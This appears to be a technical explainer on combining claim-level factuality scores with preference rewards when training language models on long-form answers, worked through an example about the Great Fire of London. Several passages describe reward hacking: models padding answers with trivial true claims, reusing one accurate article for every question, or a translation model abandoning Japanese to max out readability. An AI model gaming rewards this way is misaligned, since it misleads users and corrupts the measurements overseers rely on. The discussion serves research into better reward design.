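# Combining factuality scores with preference rewards when training models on long-form answers

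## How long-form answers are scored for truth and for quality

A long-form answer is a free-text answer of several sentences or more that makes many factual claims, such as a biography, an account of a disease, or the history of a war. Developers improve a language model's long-form answers by training it on a reward, a number meant to be higher for better answers. One such reward, the factuality score, is computed by checking the answer's statements against documents. Another, the preference reward, rates the quality of the whole answer, using either a model that learned from human comparisons or a language model acting as judge. Training needs a single signal, so anyone who wants answers that are both true and good has to choose a combination rule, the formula or procedure that turns the two scores into one, and this choice determines which errors are rewarded.

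Suppose a user asks why the Great Fire of London spread so far and what to see in the city today. A model answers, "The fire began on 2 September 1666 in a bakery on Pudding Lane. Most houses in the City were timber, and a strong east wind drove the flames. The fire destroyed more than 13,000 houses and Old St Paul's Cathedral, and killed about 10,000 people. Christopher Wren designed the present cathedral. The Monument to the fire is 202 feet tall and dates from 1667. I suggest climbing the Monument early, before the queue forms, and then walking to St Paul's."

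Of the ten statements in that answer that a reader could look up, eight are right and two are wrong. The errors are the death toll and the date of the Monument. Records from the time name only a handful of dead, and the Monument was finished in 1677. A reader couldn't look up the answer's other qualities, such as whether the death toll belongs in an answer about why the fire spread, whether the order is clear, or whether the walk is a good one.

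If the reward were only the share of true statements, the answer "The fire began in 1666" would beat the one above. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can produce one correct fact far more easily than fifty without an error, yet both answers get a perfect score. Even if the reward also counted correct facts, the paper notes, a model could score well by answering every question with the same Wikipedia article, which would be accurate and detailed but useless. These are cases of reward hacking, where the measured reward goes up but the thing it was meant to measure does not. A preference reward used alone can favor a false claim, such as 10,000 deaths in the fire, because it makes the story more gripping and a reader who doesn't check it has no reason to mark it down.

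### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual way of scoring truth goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which tested its method on biographies. The researchers thought sentences were too coarse to score because ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported information. So they split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Later work mostly calls these claims.

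The first step is to extract the claims, which for the fire answer gives the list of ten. The second is to retrieve evidence for each, from Wikipedia or a search engine. In the third, a verifier (usually a language model with the retrieved documents in front of it) labels each claim as supported or not. The last step is division:

$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.8$$

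That fraction depends on two assumptions. The first is that every claim counts equally, so the wrong date for the Monument lowers the score as much as the invented 10,000 deaths. The second is that a claim counts as "supported" if a particular source supports it. Min and colleagues chose this definition because sources can conflict, and they picked biographies and Wikipedia because conflicts and matters of opinion are rarer there.

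People first did the checking, at about $4 per biography. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts each, depending on the model. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search engine PerplexityAI 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but the study also found that precision was markedly worse in the later parts of an answer. This still matters for anyone designing a reward, because longer answers are likely to have a higher rate of errors as well as more of them.

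Human labelling, at $4 an answer, is too expensive for training, so Min and colleagues automated it. Their best estimators came within 2 percentage points of the human score for a whole system. They also warned that the estimator was less reliable on individual facts, and that ChatGPT, used as the verifier, erred mostly by accepting unsupported facts. Many such errors are tolerable when ranking systems, because mistakes in both directions partly cancel over hundreds of biographies, but a training reward is given to one answer at a time, so fewer of them cancel.

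SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) extended the method beyond biographies. The version that *HalluLens* (2025) describes uses GPT-3.5 for language processing and Google Search for evidence. SAFE also rewrites each claim so that it can be understood on its own, and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found errors in how SAFE extracts claims. It extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim. From one passage about Longwood House, it extracted four overlapping claims, each of which counts separately in the score: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

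VeriScore, Song and colleagues' own method, extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It leaves out advice, fiction and opinion, so the tip about the queue at the Monument does not affect the score. The extractor reads each sentence of the answer alongside its neighbours, which lets it replace "he" or "it" with a name. Each claim then becomes a Google query, and the verifier reads up to ten results. When Song and colleagues showed human raters claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE, the raters preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main metric.

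VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. It combines the two categories because contradictions are rare. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so. Some unsupported claims are false, and others are merely hard to look up. For example, the researchers searched extensively but found no evidence for or against the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. Other unsupported claims join two checkable facts with a link that no document states, for example that a karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. A reward built on these labels therefore pushes a model away from falsehoods but also, to some unknown degree, away from interpretation and obscure truths.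 The risk is greater for explanations of why something happened than for dates.

The original VeriScore is also too slow for training runs that score answers as the model produces them. It can take several minutes to score one answer, so Chen and colleagues had to build a faster version for their run.

### What a complete answer would contain

Precision can be measured from the claims in an answer alone, but recall requires a list of everything the answer should have included, and no such list exists for an open question. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England whose facts are nearly all correct, but which stops after she loses her place in the succession, without explaining how she regained it and became queen. FActScore cannot penalise this omission, and it does not penalise a model for declining to answer.

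SAFE's way round the problem, which VeriScore took over, is to pick a number K and treat K supported claims as enough. With S supported claims and precision P, the score is

$$R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

and zero if S is zero. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models produced in each domain, which came to 11 for everyday chatbot requests and 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that call for detailed answers. The fire answer has S = 8 and P = 0.8. It scores 0.76 at K = 11 and 0.38 at K = 32, with not a word changed.

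Published scores also vary with K. *HalluLens* reports a score of 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178, while *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the formula favours longer answers, and that when a short answer would do, a concise model scores lower if other models pad theirs. They say it is debatable whether longer answers are better.

The detail level is the number of supported claims in the answer, 8 in the example. Coverage is the share of the points a good answer should contain that appear in the answer. Suppose a good answer about the fire needs six points: the timber houses, the wind, the dry summer, the Lord Mayor's delay in pulling down houses to make a firebreak, and the two sights. The answer has four of them, so its coverage is 4/6. Adding the weight of the Monument's stone would raise the detail level but not the coverage. Coverage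 is closer to what the user wanted, but someone has to list the points first. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) does this with a separate rubric for each question, grounded in a reference document where there is one. The rubric replaces the arbitrary K with a judgment about content, and the score can be no better than the rubric.

### Where preference rewards come from, and what they miss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe for a preference reward. A model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. After many such choices, developers train a reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r. The training assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

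$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should pick A about 73% of the time. Another method avoids the extra training by prompting a general-purpose language model to judge the answers, either by grading each one or by choosing between them.

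In both cases, a single number combines everything the judge considered. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, object that reward models learn this number without any information about why annotators chose as they did. To make their reward model respond to truth in particular, they had to create the training data. They used a language model to split a sound answer into claims, corrupt the claims in believable ways and recombine them into fluent prose, then trained the reward model to prefer the original.

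*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much errors affect people's ratings of overall quality. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked, while another group marked ten types of error in the same texts. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusing to answer had the largest weight. Factual errors also lowered the score, but by much less.

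The same researchers then told models to write either assertively or cautiously, and annotated a subset of the texts themselves to check the crowdworkers' annotations. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more of them in assertive text. Assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues could not tell which causes the other. Their texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so the exact weights may not carry over to questions like the one about the fire. Assertiveness would probably still sway annotators, because noticing a confident tone takes much less effort than checking a fact.

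Language-model judges have a related weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared human and automatic grading of models' attempts at a Polish legal qualification exam. The automatic grader gave too much credit for style and length, and occasionally scored a fatally flawed answer close to a pass. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested judges that read a model's reasoning along with its answer to short factual questions. Almost every judge accepted fewer answers when stray true statements interrupted the flow of the reasoning, so fluency had evidently led them to accept some answers.

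Most tests of reward models use short texts, but *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses long answers. It covers question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Outside mathematics, a reward model has to rank one good answer above three worse ones, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The best overall score was 74.9%, from Skywork-Reward-V2, a small classifier with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 scored 74.4%.

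On question answering, the part of the test closest to the fire example, those last two scored only 58.0% and 57.1%. The small Skywork model scored 87.5% there but only 57.3% on answers from retrieved documents, so an overall score can hide large differences between tasks. All of these models date from 2025 or before, and newer judges may do better. The test is also somewhat circular. Outside mathematics, the "right" choices came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the scores measure agreement with other language models more than agreement with people.

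Language models did far worse when they graded answers one at a time than when they picked the best of a set, which matters for anyone using one as a judge in training. GPT-4.1 dropped from 74.6% to 53.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6% to 40.8%. Much of the loss came from ties, because a judge often gave the good answer and a worse one the same grade, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure.

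Huang and colleagues also tested whether reward models detect planted errors. They generated answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 100 prompts, then inserted a false statement in one copy of each answer and a true counterpart at the same place in another. GPT-4o gave the true copy the higher score less often as answers grew longer, and less often when the error was in the middle than near either end. An older Skywork classifier lost little accuracy as answers grew longer, but it detected errors mainly towards the end. For both models, the same false sentence could lower an answer's score by more or less depending on its position, though these trends may not hold for other models.

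### How a score becomes training

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets a reward r<sub>i</sub>. Its advantage is its standing within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all four rewards are equal, the prompt contributes nothing to training. In the basic form of the method, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so if the fire answer scores above its group's average, all of its sentences become more likely, including the one with the 10,000 dead. Dividing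 by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on prompts where the rewards hardly differ, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, therefore leave this step out.

The KL penalty charges the model for moving away from the model it started as. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Writing π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, and π<sub>ref</sub>(y) for the starting model's, training maximises the average of

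$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. A reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it learned from, and without a penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the training loss and leaves the reward alone; *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. The penalty is blind to the reason for a change. Drift towards accuracy and drift towards padding cost the same if they take the model equally far.

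Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without both the separate reward model and the sampling of new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the penalised objective above has an exact solution, and that one can rearrange it so that the model's own probabilities play the part of the reward. What remains is a loss on pairs, with a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d for the same prompt:

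$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(d)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(d)}\right)$$

At the start of training, π equals π<sub>ref</sub>, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the update is strongest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The DPO loss doesn't include a score, so it has the same form whether the chosen answer is slightly more accurate or the rejected answer is entirely fabricated. Any rule for combining factuality scores with preference rewards therefore has to be applied earlier, when someone decides which answer to label as chosen.

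## Ways of combining the two scores, worked on one example

Suppose a model writes four answers to the question about the Great Fire. Answer A makes only five claims, all true. Answer B covers both the causes and the sights in 20 claims, one of them wrong. Answer C is the liveliest, but the verifier finds support for only 18 of its 30 claims. Answer D makes 25 true claims about Christopher Wren's career, which the user didn't ask about. Most readers would probably pick B, but whether training favours B depends on how the two scores are combined.

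In the table below, p is an answer's factual precision and h is its preference reward, here an invented value between 0 and 1. G is a factuality score that is 1 if p = 1 and 0 if the verifier finds any error. The other rows give the reward under six rules, with the highest reward for each rule in bold.

| | A: short and true | B: full, one error | C: full, careless | D: true, off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
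| Supported claims | 5 of 5 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 30 | 25 of 25 |
| p | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| h | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5p + 0.5h | 0.65 | **0.925** | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| p · h | 0.30 | **0.855** | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| min(p, h) | 0.30 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| h if p ≥ 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | **0.90** | 0 | 0.10 |
| G · h | **0.30** | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5G + 0.5h | **0.65** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

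### Sums, products, caps and gates

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$R = w\,p + (1-w)\,h$$

Chen and colleagues used a sum of this kind, with a third term for the detail level. B wins with equal weights, and with any weight on precision between about 0.22 and 0.92. Below that range the careless answer C wins, and above it the short answer A wins. The off-topic answer D can't win at any weight, because A is just as precise and has a higher h.

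The product, R = p · h, and the cap, R = min(p, h), both rank the four answers in the same order as the equal-weight sum. Under the cap only the lower score counts, so an answer whose precision is above its quality can contain more false claims without losing reward, until its precision falls below its quality. B's quality is 0.90, so a second wrong claim, which would bring its precision down to 0.90, would not change its reward. D would still score 0.10 if 22 of its 25 claims were invented.

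A gate withholds credit for quality until precision reaches a threshold t. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give the general form, which makes one reward conditional on another. With the scores used here it is

$$R = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } p \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With t = 0.9, the gate excludes only C, and B wins. With t = 1, the rule becomes G · h, which gives B no reward despite its 19 true claims, so A wins with a reward of 0.30.

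Using G in a sum, 0.5G + 0.5h, gives the strangest ranking in the table, with B last. B loses its whole factuality score for a single error, and C loses the same amount for twelve unsupported claims, because errors after the first don't lower G any further. C then beats B on style, and even the answer about Wren's career beats them both.

Products, caps and gates also need h to be on a suitable scale. A raw score from a reward model can be negative, and then a product gives less accurate answers higher rewards. At h = −2, an answer with perfect precision scores −2, while one with half its claims wrong scores −1. A gate has the same fault, because an answer that fails it gets 0, which is higher than −2. Adding 1 to every h in the table moves A (1.30) above C (1.20) under the product but doesn't change the weighted sum's ranking.

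### Log-sigmoid sums

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, deal with the scale directly. A reward model trained on pairs learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so all its scores for a prompt could shift by a constant without changing a single prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a reference answer before transforming each reward and adding up the results:

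$$u(y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r<sub>i</sub>(y) − r<sub>i</sub><sup>ref</sup>) is the probability that people would prefer answer y to the reference on property i. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so u is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer y to the reference on every property. This holds only if the judgments on different properties are independent for a given prompt and answer.

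The transformation makes it harder for one strong score to offset a weak one. Wang and colleagues compare two answers. The first has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and the second has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but with the log-sigmoid sum and a KL penalty weighted at 1, training raises the first answer's probability about 1.8 times as much as the second's.

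Gains above the reference soon count for little. Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Training on raw scores favours the second by a factor of 10, though a person would hardly notice a difference and the reward model probably can't measure one. After the transformation, the factor is 1.01. Far below the reference, log σ(x) is close to x, so two bad scores trade off almost as they would in a plain sum. The choice of reference therefore matters, and Wang and colleagues recommend a good answer that the model can already produce. Their default is the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores.

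If p and h in the table were probabilities of beating a reference, the log-sigmoid sum would equal log(p · h) and would rank the four answers in the same order as the product, but the gaps between them would change. Under the product, B's lead over C (0.255) is larger than A's lead over D (0.20). With logarithms, A's lead over D is about three times B's lead over C, so training would do more to eliminate the worst answers.

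Precision is a share of claims, however, so it can't be read directly as the probability that one answer beats another. A developer would have to convert precision first, perhaps by training a second reward model on pairs of answers ranked by it. Wang and colleagues tested their rule on helpfulness and harmlessness, using scores that both came from human comparisons, so their results don't establish how well it would work for factuality.

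### Maximizing preference above a minimum precision

Constrained optimization sets a minimum precision τ and then raises quality as far as possible:

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[p] \ge \tau$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over prompts and answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used this approach with a limit on harmfulness instead of a minimum for precision. The paper first applied the limit to every answer, then replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every answer will comply.

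Requiring a minimum average precision is a much weaker constraint than requiring that precision of every answer. If every answer about the fire needs a precision of at least 0.9, the best policy is to always write B. If only the average has to reach 0.9, the model can write the careless answer C one time in seven and B otherwise. Average quality is then slightly higher than with B alone, but one user in seven gets an answer with twelve unsupported claims.

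To train under the limit, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on precision:

$$\mathbb{E}[h] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[p] - \tau\big)$$

Training alternates between updating the model with the current λ, the weight on precision, and updating λ itself, which rises while average precision is below τ and falls while it is above. The model is therefore always training on a weighted sum of the two scores. In the example, C scores highest while λ is below about 0.29, and B scores highest above that.

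*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the guarantees for this method hold only on average, and that averaging the parameters of a large model's successive versions isn't feasible. It replaces the penalty weight that changes during training with a fixed one that applies only when the expected cost is over the limit. Since that cost is an average over answers, the fixed penalty doesn't rule out the occasional careless answer either.

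### What one error costs

A weighted sum trades precision against quality at a constant rate. With equal weights, a 0.05 drop in precision cancels a 0.05 gain in quality, however good or bad the answer is. If one more of B's 20 claims were wrong, its quality score h would have to rise from 0.90 to 0.95 to keep the reward the same.

Under a product the rate depends on both scores. A small loss of precision Δp cancels a quality gain of about

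$$\Delta h = \frac{h}{p}\,\Delta p$$

For B this comes to about the same 0.05. For the off-topic answer D, one false claim lowers precision by 0.04, and a rise in quality from 0.10 to about 0.104 makes up for it. Under the equal-weight sum, D would need a rise of 0.04, about ten times as much. The product therefore penalizes errors in poor answers only slightly. This is a drawback on hard prompts, where a model's answers may all be poor and invented claims are a particular risk. Low precision also reduces the reward for quality under the product. An extra 0.1 of quality adds 0.1 to the score of an answer with perfect precision but only 0.06 to C's.

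A product can go further and wipe out a reward altogether if one factor falls to zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which scores the steps of a model's reasoning, avoids this by keeping every factor above zero. A version for factuality would be

$$R = h\,\big(1 - \lambda(1-p)\big), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

Here λ is a fixed number that limits the penalty. At λ = 0.5, B scores 0.88 and C scores 0.80, much closer together than under the pure product. The limit protects the training signal, but at this λ an answer made up entirely of false claims would keep half its credit for quality.

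Whether the scores are added or multiplied, the penalty for an error depends on how many claims the answer makes, because precision is the share of claims that are correct. One error lowers precision by 0.20 in a five-claim answer, 0.05 in a 20-claim answer and about 0.03 in a 30-claim answer. A model can therefore raise its precision by adding true claims instead of correcting the error. If B added 20 true but trivial claims, its precision would rise from 0.95 to 0.975, and its reward would rise too unless the quality judge marked it down for padding.

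In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Chen and colleagues' summed reward and found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies it wrote. The reward rose with the number of such claims because the factuality term outweighed the relevance term. Models trained by other methods padded their long answers at least as often, so the summed reward may not have caused the padding, but it did not discourage it.

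### Why all-or-nothing scores favour short answers

Suppose each claim a model makes has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with 5 claims then has a 77% chance (0.95<sup>5</sup>) of containing no errors, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance, and one with 30 has a 21% chance. A score that counts only error-free answers therefore falls as answers get longer, even though average precision is 0.95 at every length.

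How strongly this favours brevity depends on how much the extra claims raise quality. Under G · h, an answer of A's length and quality earns 0.3 × 0.77 = 0.23 on average, and one of B's length and quality earns 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.32. The longer answer still does better because its quality is three times as high. But every further claim multiplies the chance of passing by 0.95, so adding one increases the average reward only if it raises quality by more than 5% of its current value. The first few claims about the fire easily do that, though the twentieth may not. If the model's accuracy falls below about 93%, the short answer earns more on average.

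Under p · h, by contrast, adding a claim that is as likely to be true as the others leaves average precision unchanged, so any improvement in quality raises the combined score on average.

Real errors aren't independent, because a model that gets one fact wrong may build on it. This clustering leaves more long answers free of errors than the calculation suggests. Min and colleagues also found that precision falls towards the end of an answer, which has the opposite effect.

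Mistakes by the verifier make the problem worse. A verifier that wrongly flags 3% of true claims fails 14% of perfect answers with five claims and 60% of those with 30 claims, since 0.97<sup>30</sup> is about 0.40. Under a weighted sum or a product, the same verifier would lower the average precision of a perfect answer only from 1 to 0.97, whatever its length.

That 3% is enough to reverse the comparison between short and long answers under G · h. If 95% of claims are true and the verifier flags every false claim but also 3% of true ones, the probability that a claim passes is about 0.92. The short answer now earns 0.20 on average and the long one 0.18, so the model would learn to write less because the verifier wrongly flags some true claims.

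Some verifiers do far worse than 3%. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged, without showing them its verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Together with its overall agreement of 84%, these figures imply that it rejected roughly one in five of the claims that both people considered supported. At that rate, only a third of perfect five-claim answers would pass an all-or-nothing test, as would about one in a thousand perfect 30-claim answers.

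The estimate is rough because the audit was small and the two people agreed on only 78% of claims. It may also be too high for better-documented topics, where a search is more likely to support a true claim. The choice of documents makes a large difference. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, measured precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. For 90% of perfect 30-claim answers to pass, a verifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one true claim in 285.

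### What GRPO adds

Under GRPO, a rule's effect depends on which other answers the model wrote. If A, B, C and D form one group, their advantages are as follows.

| Rule | A: short and true | B: full, one error | C: full, careless | D: true, off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5p + 0.5h | −0.57 | +1.36 | +0.48 | −1.27 |
| p · h | −0.57 | +1.36 | +0.47 | −1.26 |
| min(p, h) | −0.58 | +1.40 | +0.41 | −1.24 |
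| G · h | +1.63 | −0.82 | −0.82 | 0 |
| 0.5G + 0.5h | +1.52 | −1.18 | −0.51 | +0.17 |
| p and h standardized separately, then averaged | −0.02 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.28 |

The sum, the product and the cap give almost identical advantages, so the choice between them hardly matters for this group. All three make C more likely despite its twelve unsupported claims, because two of the other three answers are thin or off topic.

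The gate G · h has a more basic problem. If every answer in a group contains an error, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt about truth or quality. This can happen often. If 90% of a model's claims are true and each answer contains 30 claims, every answer will contain an error in about 71% of groups of eight. The figure would be higher if the model repeated the same false belief across answers.

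A sum such as 0.5G + 0.5h still gives a signal in such a group, but G is zero for every answer, so the model learns only about quality. In a group made up of only B and C, it would learn to write like C. Lowering the weight on h doesn't help if the training method divides by the group's standard deviation. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that when no answer earns the main reward, this division cancels the weight on the other one. A sum of 0.9G + 0.1h would give B and C exactly the same advantages as 0.1G + 0.9h. Versions of GRPO that leave out the division keep the weight.

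Using p in place of G helps, because precision usually differs between two flawed answers. Gating only part of the reward also helps, because an answer that fails the gate can still get a higher reward if it is more accurate. Liu and colleagues count the easier reward only when the harder one meets a threshold, but always include the harder one in the sum. With precision as the harder reward, a threshold of 0.9 and equal weights, C's reward falls from 0.80 to 0.30, while B's stays at 0.925.

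### Scores with different spreads

When two scores have equal weights, the one that varies more within a group has more influence on the total. In the group above, the standard deviation of h is 0.38 and that of p is 0.17, so differences in quality mostly decide the total. The advantages under 0.5p + 0.5h have a correlation of about −0.39 with precision, so training pushes precision down in this group even though precision has half the weight.

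Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the general result. For a large group and two rewards that are uncorrelated with each other, it reduces to

$$\text{corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}$$

where σ<sub>i</sub> is the standard deviation of reward i and A is the advantage. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, as in their simulation, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little say in training. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes the same effect as an implicit weight: GRPO discounts the steadier reward by the ratio of the two standard deviations.

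Ichihara and colleagues also saw this happen when they trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. It answered in simple English and got a readability score of 0.99 out of 1.

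The usual remedy is to put the scores on a common scale within each group before combining them. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, did this when they trained a model to write texts of thousands of words with rewards for length, writing quality and format. They normalized each reward within its group and then averaged the resulting advantages:

$$A_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(A_{\text{length}} + A_{\text{write}} + A_{\text{format}}\big)$$

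They wanted to keep a score with large numbers, such as length, from outweighing the quality of the writing. None of the three rewards checks facts in detail, a limitation Wu and colleagues acknowledge, but the same method works for p and h. In the last row of the table of advantages, B still has the highest advantage, but the careless answer C goes from +0.48 to −0.31, so training now makes it less likely.

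Standardizing each reward separately also preserves some differences that are lost when GRPO standardizes the total. Liu and colleagues give an example with two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one answer scores 0 on both rewards, standardizing the total gives the other answer the same advantage whether it scores 1 on one reward or on both. Standardizing the rewards separately gives it twice the advantage if it scores 1 on both rather than on one. Liu and colleagues then rescale the combined advantages across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

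The drawback is that a score gets its full influence even when it hardly varies. Suppose four answers of 30 claims each are entirely correct, but the verifier wrongly flags one claim in one of them. Their precision scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.967. Standardized, these become +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, the same values as if the fourth answer had been entirely false. In a plain sum, the error would have lowered that answer's reward by less than 0.02 before GRPO compared the totals. Normalization also doesn't correct for one reward being easier to earn than the other. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that rules treating two rewards alike drift towards the easier one.

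## Fine-Grained RLHF and separate rewards for separate segments

All the rules in the previous section produce one number for the whole answer, even when the verifier's labels show exactly which claim is wrong. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an answer earned its reward. Basic GRPO doesn't address this problem, because it gives every token the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that it therefore reinforces the filler in a successful answer as strongly as the step that made the answer succeed.

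Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced segment-level rewards for long answers in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), uses a separate reward model for each kind of error and assigns each score to the segment it describes.

### Three reward models and where their scores go

The relevance model scores the smallest segments, sub-sentences, which Wu and colleagues create by splitting sentences at commas and semicolons. A sub-sentence gets −1 if the model predicts that it is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and +1 otherwise. The factuality model gives each whole sentence −1 if it predicts an incorrect or unverifiable fact, and +1 otherwise. The completeness model gives the entire answer a single score. Wu and colleagues trained it on pairs of answers to the same question,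 one of which left out less information than the other.

Each score goes to the last token of its segment. The reward for token t is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t)}$$

Here k indexes the three reward models, L<sub>k</sub> is the number of segments that model k scores, and R<sub>k</sub>(j) is its score for segment j. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 at that segment's last token, T<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup>, and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the KL penalty, applied to every token a<sub>t</sub>. Wu and colleagues set the weights w to 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The reward is still a weighted sum, but its terms apply at different points in the answer.

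For example, an answer might include the sentence "The fire destroyed more than 13,000 houses and Old St Paul's Cathedral, and killed about 10,000 people." The relevance model scores the parts before and after the comma separately. If both are relevant, each earns +0.3. The sentence also gets −0.5 for factuality at the full stop because the death toll is false. The next sentence, which names Wren as the architect of the present cathedral, still earns +0.5 for factuality.

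Wu and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that predates GRPO. PPO uses a second model, the value model, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage depends on how the rewards from that point onward differ from the predictions, with differences further ahead counting for less. Wu and colleagues used a discount of 0.95 per token for question answering, so a difference 60 tokens ahead has at most about 5% of the weight of an immediate one. The penalty for the death toll therefore spreads back a little, to the words just before it, but doesn't affect the sentences that follow.

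### The QA-Feedback data

To train the reward models, Wu and colleagues built a dataset called QA-Feedback from an existing collection of ambiguous factual questions, such as "When did the Rams go to St Louis?" It has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. Each question comes with relevant Wikipedia passages, so the model reads the facts instead of recalling them. A sentence counts as factual if it agrees with the passages. The reference answers average about 65 words, which is short for long-form answers.

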